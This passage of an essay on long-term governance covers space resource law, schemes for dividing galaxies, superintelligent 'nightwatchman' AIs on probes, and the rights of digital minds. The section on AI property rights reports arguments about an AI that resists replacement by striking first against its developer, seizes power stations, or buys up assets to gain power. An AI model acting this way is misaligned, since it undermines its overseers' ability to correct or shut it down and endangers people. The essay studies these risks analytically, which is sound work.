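The United States adopted the first view in a 2015 law that entitles US citizens to own, transport and sell space resources they obtain. The law also disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws, and Russia has criticized the approach. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched with seven partners in 2020, take the same position on extraction. They also allow for "safety zones" around operations, within which others are expected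 to coordinate. About sixty countries have signed the accords, but China and Russia have not.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system the common heritage of mankind. It commits its parties to set up an international system for managing the resources of these bodies when exploitation is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states are parties, and the United States, China and Russia are not among them.

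A working group of the United Nations' space committee is trying to find common ground on the use of space resources, and issued an *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) in March of that year. By October, delegates still had no common understanding on a clause under which extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). At the 2026 session, the working group agreed that its leaders would circulate a consolidated draft by early September and that talks would resume on September 24. The target for consensus is 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026). Even if delegates reach consensus, the principles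 may not be binding, because a draft preamble published by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, contains a bracketed passage, still open to negotiation, under which they would create no legal rights or obligations.

### A company that mines a whole asteroid

Suppose an American company sends robots to a metal-rich asteroid one kilometer across. It contains about two billion tonnes of material, roughly as much as the world's annual steel production. The company first sells a few thousand tonnes to builders in orbit. It never claims the asteroid itself, but over twenty years its robots take all of it apart and turn it into solar collectors, which power the mining of the next asteroid.

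Under American law, the company owns every tonne it has extracted. It is unclear whether the company has also appropriated a celestial body "by means of use". If extracting the first tonne was lawful, it is hard to say which later tonne was not, yet by the end nothing is left for anyone else to explore or use. The fishing analogy fails here because a trawler does not remove the sea.

A Chinese company might land on the far side while work was under way. The two companies' governments would owe each other "due regard" under the Outer Space Treaty, but the treaty does not specify how much room that means or who should give way. A poorer country might ask for a share, since Article I requires that the use of space benefit all countries, but the treaty sets no formula for sharing and creates no fund. It also gives no court automatic authority to settle these disputes. The mining company's own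 government would supervise it, and that government might gain the most from the mine.

### Whether to set limits now

People who want limits can point out that using too much is a worse mistake than using too little, because a later generation can still mine an asteroid that this one left alone but cannot restore one that was used up. Delay in setting limits also matters more when growth is fast. An industry that doubled every year would go from using 1 percent of the material within reach to using all of it in less than seven years. The UN working group, which began in 2021, will have spent about six years on its recommendations if it finishes on time.

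Others object to who would benefit. Nick Dowson, in *Who owns the skies?*, argues that the new space race will worsen global inequality and extend conflict, and that space should again be a place for all humankind. In These Times' *Billionaires Want to Be the Gatekeepers of the Solar System* criticizes President Trump's executive order declaring that the United States does not view space "as a global commons". 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also warns that competition in space, or even uncertainty about who is liable for damage, could make war between great powers more likely.

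One argument against limits is that they would discourage investment. In Reason's *Why you can't settle Mars or colonize the Moon* (2026), Rainer Zitelmann argues that settlement needs real property rights and that the Outer Space Treaty stands in the way. A company is unlikely to spend billions on a mine if a competitor can lawfully move in next door, or if a court may later decide that the company had no right to sell the ore. Clear title would also let companies borrow against their claims and sell them to better operators. Developing space could bring large benefits, including cheap power and moving heavy industry away from where people live. A limit written today could also be badly designed, since nobody yet knows which resources will prove scarce, and countries that ignored it would gain an advantage over those that complied.

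The investment argument is strong for mines that might open in the next decade but much weaker for taking apart whole asteroids. An early miner needs secure ownership of its ore and protection at its site for some years. A treaty could grant both to mining operations below a certain size and require international consent for larger ones. This limit would cost investors little now, because no company is close to operating at that scale.

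It would be hard to get the likely leader to accept a threshold that would one day bind mainly itself. RAND, the research institute, argues that the advantage of a military first move in space has to be measured against the result of waiting, which depends on what rivals are expected to do. The same reasoning applies here. If the United States expected China to respect a limit, it would lose less by respecting one too. Large-scale mining would be hard to hide from telescopes, so each country could check on the other. The best time to agree would be while both still thought they might end up as the follower.

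## How could star systems and galaxies be shared out?

Nearly everything that anyone could ever use lies outside the solar system, so agreements between states about asteroids and sunlight would cover very little of it. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and spacecraft launched soon could in principle reach as much matter as about 20 billion Milky Ways contain. The expansion of the universe is carrying everything else out of range.

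In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that about six hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, robots take Mercury apart to build solar collectors, which power the launchers. Each probe then builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends some of them onward. A rough check supports the estimate, since that much energy, divided among 20 billion galaxies, could send about three-quarters of a tonne to each at 99 percent of the speed of light if the launchers wasted nothing. Much of that mass would have to be fuel for braking, and nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

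A company or country with only a thousandth of the Sun's output could collect that much energy, and so launch the whole fleet, in 250 days. Keeping any one power from monopolizing the solar system would therefore not settle who gets the stars, because several smaller powers could each have enough energy to try for all of them.

Settled star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, which would let an initial division of them last. The first settlers at a star could use its entire output for defense, while attackers would have only what they could carry across light-years. This is a reasonable guess about weapons nobody has designed, and a large alliance of systems might still overwhelm a single one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", with the first country or company to grab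 resources holding them indefinitely.

### What a race would waste

A first-come, first-served rule needs no treaty or registry. Its main drawback is that competitors may use up much of what they own to get more.

Suppose two parties each own half of one galaxy, worth 0.5 to each of them, and compete for a second galaxy worth 1. Each turns some of its property into ships, and they split the second galaxy in proportion to what they spent. If the first party spends *a* and the second spends *b*, the first ends up with

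0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first party loses one unit for each extra unit it spends, while its share grows at a rate of *b*/(*a* + *b*)². It gains by spending more until that rate falls to 1, when (*a* + *b*)² = *b*. The same reasoning for the second party gives (*a* + *b*)² = *a*. So *a* equals *b*, which means 4*a*² = *a*, and each spends 0.25. Each party uses up half of what it had, wins half of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy, each would have 1. The race wastes 0.5, a quarter of the possible total of 2. Neither party can avoid this loss by spending nothing on its own, because the other could then take the whole galaxy with a token effort.

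The example assumes two equal parties who choose at the same time, cannot make a binding agreement, and value new territory as much as what they already own. More competitors make the result worse. If ten parties each start with a tenth of the first galaxy, each uses up 0.09 of a galaxy from its share of 0.1, and together they waste 45 percent of the total.

The result depends most on the assumption that shares follow spending, and people who have thought about the physics disagree about it. Spending more can beat a head start. A probe traveling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would overtake one that left a year earlier at 99 percent after about 110 years. The faster probe would need three and a half times as much energy per kilogram, and would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, about 23,000 years sooner. But adding each further nine to the speed more than triples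 the energy needed and saves only a tenth as much time as the previous nine.

If extra spending hardly changes the split, little is wasted. For example, if shares depended on spending raised to the power of 0.1, each party would spend 0.025 and they would lose only 2.5 percent of the total. But if the first to arrive takes the whole galaxy, a lead of 23,000 years is enough to win it, and the two could use up as much as the galaxy is worth. Once extra speed stopped helping, they could also put their energy into more ships or into warships.

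### Six rules

An agreed division would avoid the race if people kept to it. The main proposals differ in who gains and in how people would prepare for them.

| Rule | Who gains | What it rewards beforehand | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The leaders in space industry | Speed, at almost any cost | Competitors burn what they are competing for |
| Auction | People who are rich at the time of the sale | Building up wealth before the sale | A few buyers take most of it, or a later government cancels the sale |
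| Equal shares that people can sell | Everyone at first, then the buyers | Saving money to buy other people's shares | Most people sell early and cheaply |
| Equal shares that people cannot sell | Everyone alive at the time | Very little, apart from getting on the list | Owners cannot make trades that would help them, or make them in secret |
| Release in stages | Whoever qualifies at each stage | Influence over the later stages | The winners of the first stage cancel the rest |
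| Collective ownership | Whoever controls the collective body | Political power | Deadlock, neglect or capture by a faction |

If galaxies were auctioned today and people offered all the world's wealth, about $500 trillion, for 20 billion of them, the average price would be $25,000. At that price, a billionaire could buy 40,000 galaxies, and someone without savings could buy none. If the price turned out to be a tiny fraction of the real value, a later government would have good reason to void the sale. In *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, Landymore (2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded the investment firm Situational Awareness, said he was saving money to buy galaxies, and mocks him for ignoring the speed of light.

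The most detailed scheme for dividing space accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The scheme appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the scheme out of the main text because they worried that auctions for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers.

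In the epilogue, a treaty distributes claims widely and lets people sell them for assets on Earth. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this would leave people who were already wealthy in control. It sets aside a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers making people wait before they can sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic. Another option it considers is releasing 10 percent of the resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. It warns that if people expect bargaining power to determine their share, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce its dangers.

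Critics reply that tradable claims would make today's inequality permanent, because poor people would have the strongest reasons to sell and the rich could afford to buy. Sellers could not earn their share back once human labor was worth little. Defenders can answer that even the poorest would be rich by present standards. The critics accept that but think large differences in resources would still matter. A person soon has enough houses, but a mind that runs on energy can use more of it to live longer. Someone with a thousand galaxies could therefore live roughly a thousand times longer than someone with one. This argument is weaker if people would not want such long lives, or would stop caring about extra years long before their energy ran out.

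The critics' point about incentives is more immediate. If people believe they will keep forever whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have reason to take reckless bets and to fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The supplement warns of the same danger, and letting people sell their claims freely, as in the epilogue, would encourage it.

A ban on sales would remove much of that incentive. Many countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and American law stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits. A ban would also protect people from selling for very little, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s. It would have to cover long leases too, since a thousand-year lease would amount to a sale. But a ban would also prevent people with no interest in a distant galaxy from exchanging it for something they did want. Letting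 owners sell what their galaxies produce, but not the galaxies themselves, would partly solve this problem.

Releasing star systems and galaxies in stages would let people correct problems with one round before starting the next. One version would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later process. The first round would cover something like ten million stars, leaving more than 99.9 percent of the Milky Way's stars, and all other galaxies, unallocated. The danger is that the winners of the first round might be strong enough to cancel the second. If later rounds allocate shares by headcount, people would also have an incentive to make copies of themselves. Treating all copies as one claimant would prevent this, but then someone has to decide when a copy has become a separate person.

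### The case for medium-sized claims

Goldstein and Salib think clear, tradable, individual claims of medium size usually work best. They argue that common ownership tends to invite overuse and weakens the incentive to put resources to good use. If claims are very small, anyone planning a large project must bargain with many owners, and each can hold out for more money. Goldstein and Salib favor medium-sized claims even if they go to whoever arrives first. They expect an early lead to fade, as early leads did in oil and steel, and governments can tax the rich to help the poor.

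The objection to small claims is weak against equal shares of distant space. Twenty billion galaxies divided among eight billion people comes to two and a half galaxies each, which is a large holding. Owners who refuse to sell can obstruct projects such as railways, which need many adjoining plots, but few projects would need thousands of neighboring galaxies. The objection is much stronger against giving everyone on Earth a share in each asteroid.

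Trade moves resources to whoever will pay the most, and once labor is worth little, what people can pay depends on what they already own. An efficient market could therefore leave nearly everything with the heirs of the first owners. Goldstein and Salib rely on taxation to prevent this, but a government would have to collect the tax from owners who may be thousands of light-years away and able to defend themselves. Their argument is stronger inside the solar system, where a government can reach the people it taxes.

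Political feasibility is a bigger problem for equal shares than efficiency is. A few governments and companies will probably do the bargaining, and they have little reason to give a farmer in Bangladesh as much as a shareholder in California. But every other formula obviously favors somebody, so negotiators who cannot agree on anything else might settle on one share per person.

### The treaty of 1700

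Any early allocation assumes that people understand the claims they are giving up. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* questions this with an imaginary treaty from 1700, in which England gives the other major powers all of Canada in return for the entire Milky Way outside Earth. Hardly anyone today would feel bound by it, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for people now alive and had no idea how much they were signing away. The essay applies the same reasoning to a country such as Singapore that offers money or minerals for a large part of the reachable universe. That reasoning applies equally well to a person who sells a galaxy to pay off a mortgage.

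A sale is not usually canceled just because the seller didn't know what the property was worth. Farmers sell mineral rights without knowing what lies under their fields, and the buyers take a risk too. But a farmer can look up what similar land has sold for, and there are no past sales of galaxies to compare. In 1700 nobody knew that other galaxies existed, and today people can count them but have little idea what a mature civilization would do with one. This ignorance is a much stronger objection to permanent sales than to leases or a small first stage of allocation.

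Spain and Portugal once made a bargain of this kind. *carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how they agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had reports from a single voyage and no maps, and Columbus believed until his death that he had reached Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of that line. But France, England and the Netherlands never accepted it and founded colonies on the Spanish side, and the line lasted best where Spain or Portugal had settled.

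Even if early claims were forbidden, someone would still have to decide what each party gets if negotiations fail. One reader of the night-watchman essay points out that war is now the last resort in any dispute between states, so if an AI prevents war, negotiators need another fallback. Existing borders and property could serve on Earth, but nobody owns the unclaimed galaxies. If nobody may launch until everyone agrees, a patient power can hold out for better terms, while a first come, first served rule favors whoever is ahead.

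### Would anyone respect a claim?

Some people think that debating who should own galaxies is pointless because property rights would not survive superintelligence. *dos capital* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He compares relying on legal ownership to writing a claim on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that property rights have not held up well through changes this large in the past.

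An obedient AI would not throw out human property claims on its own initiative, but the people it obeys might. The Aztecs were rich in gold, and the Spanish took it because they had the stronger army. A deed to a galaxy would likewise protect its owner only as far as the people commanding the strongest AI were willing to enforce it. They might well enforce it, since many of them would owe their position to existing property law and may find it easier to keep that law than to agree on a replacement. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander regards a future captured by oligarchs as a narrow possibility between annihilation and abundance for all. Even if he is right about the odds, an abundant society would still have to decide who owns what.

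### An AI on every probe

A government that wanted to protect claims would also have to do so across enormous distances. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbors might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the response to another. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Delaney and Taylor conclude that enforcement has to be local and stop violations before they happen. They develop a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement that every probe leaving for another star should carry a superintelligent AI to guard other people's property. They call this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people and their property and does nothing else.

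After a probe arrived, its nightwatchman would keep itself more powerful than anything else in the new colony. To do this, it might have to monitor the growth of industry and inspect any other superintelligence the colonists built. It would not let a new probe leave without a copy of itself on board, so the system would spread with settlement. It would also enforce limits on wasteful racing.

Besides protecting property, the nightwatchman would enforce bans on creating suffering on an astronomical scale and on doing anything that might destroy the rest of the universe. Delaney and Taylor's main example for the second ban is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light, though physics may not allow it. They include both bans because even a perfect defense against invasion would not protect anyone from vacuum decay started by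 a neighbor, or let outsiders rescue a colony's victims. They argue that with billions of galaxies developing separately, even a very rare disaster becomes practically certain to happen somewhere.

The nightwatchman could also make long-distance trade possible. A person on Earth might promise to spend resources on something that a partner in Andromeda values, in return for the same promise. If the partner cheated, the person on Earth would keep spending resources for more than two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both sides deliver. Delaney and Taylor suggest that the nightwatchman might also collect taxes for public goods, and that legitimate authorities could send it new rules. Rules sent from Earth could take millions of years to reach distant colonies, which might live under outdated law in the meantime.

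They admit that the plan is itself a form of lock-in, and that a code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress everywhere. If the code is too narrow or too easy to change, somebody will find a way around it. They want people to choose the final code only after careful reflection, which may mean launching later.

Another drawback is that a single bug could affect every colony. Using many different designs would help, but would also make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that all are exposed. If the colonies use a hundred independent designs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is flawed, though a single flaw would expose only about one colony in a hundred. Using many designs would be better for harms that stay local,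 such as cruelty within a colony, but a single well-tested design would be safer for vacuum decay, where one failure is enough to destroy everything.

The nightwatchman would also have to monitor people closely enough to detect weapons, unauthorized spacecraft and attempts to disable it. This could mean watching every large industrial site, and some people would value a future under such surveillance less. Delaney and Taylor suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. The distance would contain a disaster such as vacuum decay, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering inside a galaxy. Delaney and Taylor would not trust any present government with this much surveillance, and would probably oppose their own plan if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only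 the narrow code.

The plan also depends on every probe having a nightwatchman, because a single probe without one could found colonies that sent out more such probes. Somebody would therefore need the power to stop every unauthorized launch from the solar system, and they could also use that power to keep rivals out of space.

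## Who may create digital minds, and what standing should they have?

Most of the beings who ever live around other stars will probably be digital, for reasons MacAskill gives in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. Digital minds could copy themselves far faster than people have children, would use less energy, would not need air or mild temperatures, and would travel between stars much more easily. Rules people make for the first few digital minds could therefore end up applying to nearly everyone.

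Societies face three separate choices about digital minds. Somebody has to decide whether to create minds that may have interests. Whoever builds them chooses what they will want. Lawmakers then decide what standing they have, which could be anything from that of a piece of software to that of a citizen. A society could get one of these choices right and another wrong. For example, it might create contented minds but not protect them from a later owner who made them miserable.

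### Creating minds that have claims

Creating a mind is hard to reverse because the mind has moral claims once it exists. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that these claims could be much stronger than any person's. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Digital minds might become super-beneficiaries because they need few resources to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

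Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much. Someone designing a mind from scratch would not have to copy this imbalance.

Another of Shulman and Bostrom's reasons is that digital minds could quickly become very numerous. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses individuals with groups. A billion digital minds with ordinary needs have a large combined claim, but none of them is a super-beneficiary. The difference matters to anyone who denies that many small claims can together outweigh one person's life. They could resist the billion minds' combined claim, but would find it harder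 to resist the claim of a single mind with far more at stake than any human.

Before such minds exist, people can reasonably disagree about whether to create them. Some hold, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's phrase, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is good reason not to if they would take resources from people already alive. Others think that failing to create so many good lives would be a loss comparable to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom point out that once these minds exist, Narveson's principle no longer gives a reason to withhold resources from them, and a simple utilitarian would give them everything, even if humanity starved.

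Most people would reject that conclusion, but more ordinary principles also lead to problems. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income of $20,000 a year, and the digital population grows to ten times the human one. If the government divides the same budget equally, each recipient gets about $1,800. A person could not live well on that, though a digital mind might. The government could restore the original payments by deleting the digital minds, but that would kill beings with as much right to live as anyone else. Companies might also delete minds routinely, to replace old models with newer ones that do more work on the same hardware.

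Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Humans would do very well, since 0.01 percent of the 20 billion galaxies' worth of matter within reach is 2 million galaxies' worth. The main difficulty is making the deal last, because the humans who depend on it would be slower and far less numerous than the super-beneficiaries.

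### Choosing what they want

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. Many people would object to engineering a child's desires before birth, so they ask whether engineering a digital mind's desires would be any better. They see two differences. Programmers cannot leave the matter to nature, because any way of building a mind gives it some preferences. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with the implanted ones, but designers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflicts.

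Companies will also have commercial reasons to shape digital minds' preferences. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two opposing pressures. Customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, including imitations of dead relatives. But companies will want to keep owning their AIs, so they may train them to deny being sentient or to say that they prefer to serve. They compare this to the breeding of broiler chickens, which now grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s. AI developers could choose a mind's wants much more precisely than breeders, who had to work with whatever variation chickens offered.

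These choices may last because they can leave no one who would object to them. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a dictator whose subjects were all designed to approve of him would not need to spy on them. Free societies could have a milder version of this problem. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works this way too, it could stop once each generation designs the next to agree with it.

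A drawback of Shulman and Bostrom's plan is that digital minds built to support human privileges could not tell us whether those privileges were fair, because their agreement would only show that the training had worked. Leaving their views more open would preserve this check on fairness but make their agreement less secure.

### Protection, wages and property

Protection from suffering is the most modest right a digital mind might have. Proposals include a right to be switched off on request and a ban on torture. Blackmailers might use torture to put pressure on anyone who cared about the victim. If digital minds can suffer, these rules would prevent great harm and require little sacrifice. They would also give an AI with aims of its own less reason to rebel. But nobody knows what is bad for a program, or whether deleting it counts as death if somebody can later restore it from a stored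 copy. Developers also rely on monitoring, retraining and shutdown to keep AI under control, and all three might harm a digital mind.

If AIs had a right to own their labor, employers would have to pay them for their work. MacAskill notes that this could slow an intelligence explosion, since AI research would cost more. But if only one country granted this right, it would fall behind the others. Wages would not guarantee AIs a good life either. Because copies are so cheap, Shulman and Bostrom expect that competition could push pay down toward the cost of electricity and hardware. A digital worker could then be legally free but earn barely enough to keep running.

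MacAskill also worries that people in power will get used to owning AIs and will not want to give them up. By the time a legislature considered freeing AI workers, most pensions and tax revenue might depend on the companies that owned those workers. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid the owners £20 million, about 40 percent of a year's government spending. Buying out the owners would be much harder in an economy that ran almost entirely on AI labor.

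Rights to hold property, make contracts and sue would go further. AIs could then save and invest, and people would have to bargain with them. The best-known argument for these rights does not depend on whether AIs can feel anything.

### Would property rights make people safer?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that these rights would protect humans. They consider AIs that have their own goals and can plan. Today such an AI would be its developer's property. If its goals overlapped with the developer's by 40 percent, for example, the developer would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80 percent. The AI would expect this and try to prevent it, and the developer would expect the AI to resist. Each side would therefore do best to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace.

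Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because it already expects to be shut down. Promising not to shut it down would not help much either, because people could break the promise as soon as they had a better AI. A peace treaty would not be credible, because the loser of a war would not survive to enforce it in court.

Salib and Goldstein think small trades can succeed where these large promises fail. For example, a court can enforce an agreement in which an AI supplies a cancer drug in return for some computing power. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and over many years the trades could be worth more than winning a war.

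Suppose a war between humanity and an AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, it could expect 72 percent from a war and humanity only 8 percent. Both sides would still have reason to avoid war, but people might have to settle for little more than 8 percent.

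The safety argument also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and that does every job better than humans. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people to look after its servers and saving its chips for mathematics. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it does better to seize the power stations and let people starve. The argument therefore depends on which resource runs short, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

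The two propose strict limits alongside these rights. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, since either could quickly upset the balance of power. They also oppose broad privacy rights for AIs, because wars are more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. AIs that own property might have to report how they use computing power, and might not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence.

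Salib and Goldstein would grant basic rights early, as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit. People could keep everything that weak AIs produce, so letting the AIs keep some of it would be a believable sign of goodwill. MacAskill, however, warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control of them. AIs that already owned a great deal would start any takeover attempt from a stronger position.

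Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its wealth to become unbeatable, but they think regulation could prevent this. They also expect that people would quickly unite to withdraw AIs' rights after a failed attack. That seems right for an open attack, but an AI that slowly bought up companies and land might never provoke such a response. By then, many people might work for AIs or hold shares in their businesses, and would lose money if those rights ended.

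The safety argument would apply to AIs that developers had failed to make obedient, and perhaps to digital copies of human minds, which would keep the ambitions of the people they came from. It does not apply to obedient AI, which has no aims of its own to fight for. If an obedient AI can suffer, though, it may still need protection for its own sake.

### When voters can copy themselves

Suppose the digital population starts at 1 percent of the human one and doubles every year. If every mind has one vote, digital voters outnumber people after about six years and eight months. The last column shows the result if a constitution capped the digital share at 20 percent of all votes.

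| Years | Digital minds per 100 people | Digital share of votes | Weight of a digital vote under the cap (human vote = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 14% | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 39% | 0.39 |
| 7 | 128 | 56% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 256 | 72% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91% | 0.02 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 99.99% | 0.00002 |

In a country that votes every four years, digital voters could go from 14 percent of the electorate at one election to 72 percent at the next. If changing the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, people would lose the power to change it on their own a year before they lost their ordinary majority. Even starting with a hundredth as many digital minds would delay the loss of that ordinary majority by less than seven years.

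Wealthy people could also buy elections by paying for enough computers to run millions of AI voters who agree with them. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to any AI that serves a particular person, since it would only repeat that person's vote. Under this rule, obedient AIs would never vote. But a company could build AIs that officially serve nobody and still share all its opinions. Goldstein and Salib also suggest adding random variation to the political views of new AIs, which would make this harder.

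Limits on copying digital minds would slow their population growth and protect welfare budgets. Shulman and Bostrom compare such copying to a world in which people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments there would surely ration births or make parents put up enough money in advance to support each child. But countries that allowed unlimited copying would gain more workers, and someone with a private data center might be able to make copies in secret.

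Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who copies themselves would have to share their vote with the copies. A mind that made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. This removes the incentive to make copies in order to win elections, but a copy that had lived its own life for fifty years would still have only a thousandth of a vote. The rule would also have to cover new minds that are not exact copies, or people could get around it by making small changes. If it did, the number of digital votes would never grow, and later minds could only inherit shares of the votes given to the first digital minds.

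A cap is simpler and protects humans however fast the digital population grows, but it eventually makes each digital vote almost worthless. After twenty years in the example, about 42,000 digital votes would equal one human vote.

A legislature with separate human and digital chambers would let each group block laws that the other wanted. Goldstein and Salib mention the United States Senate, which gives small states as many seats as large ones, as an existing protection against majorities. Two chambers would be fairer than a cap if the law started out fair to both groups. But if the law initially let people own digital minds, the human chamber could block any change to that forever. Whoever copied themselves fastest would still control the digital chamber unless another rule prevented it.

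Shulman and Bostrom worry that special privileges for humans could resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose testing any rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. Limiting copying and requiring copies to share a vote arguably pass this test. A cap on digital minds' share of the vote is harder to defend under it, because the cap takes voting power even from minds that have never copied themselves.

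Digital minds could also have rights without the vote. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but they note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreigners who cannot vote in federal elections. Few governments tax foreign businesses to the point of ruin, because they would lose the benefits of trade. This incentive would give less protection to digital minds that could not leave the country or had nothing scarce to sell.

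### What experts and the public expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. It asked about computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 20 percent chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. If the first one arrived by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a billion people within five years. Opinion on banning their creation until 2040 was mixed but leaned slightly in favor. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that a ban would delay the first digital minds until the stakes were higher.

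Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously, but a larger survey gave a similar date. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median respondent in each group gave a 50% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, though support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* found similar priorities among law professors.

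Other polls suggest that these views are not very settled. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* reports that Americans expect sentient AI within two to five years, which is hard to reconcile with even odds by 2050. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that in 2023 about one in five American adults already believed some AI was sentient, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. In the same year, 62 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. Someone can consistently support both a ban and legal rights if they think that nobody should create such minds but that any that exist deserve protection.

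Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 Americans who had used AI for emotional support and may feel closer to AI than most. When asked what rights very advanced AIs should have, 38 percent chose limited rights, 34 percent said none, and only 8 percent said such AIs should eventually have rights like those of humans. The margin of error was nearly seven points, so the first two groups could easily be the same size.

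### What laws and companies do now

AI systems are property today, and several American states have passed laws to stop them from becoming legal persons, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Idaho and Utah laws make no exception for an AI that turns out to be conscious. They also rule out personhood for animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property or marrying.

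These laws would block the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein want, but they leave room for protection from suffering. Animals are property too, and laws against cruelty still protect them. Legal personhood doesn't require the ability to feel, since corporations are legal persons. The state laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal, so they are not early decision points by themselves. The same rule might become one if it were written into a constitution that AI enforced.

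Anthropic has done the most on model welfare among the leading AI companies. Caviola and Saad note that it started a research program on the welfare of its models and published a welfare assessment of one of them. In August 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Keeping the weights costs little and would let a later society revive a model it decided had been wrongly retired.

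Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. This would spare people from becoming attached to machines that feel nothing. But an AI trained not to seem conscious might be conscious anyway, and then nobody would notice.

### Mistakes in both directions

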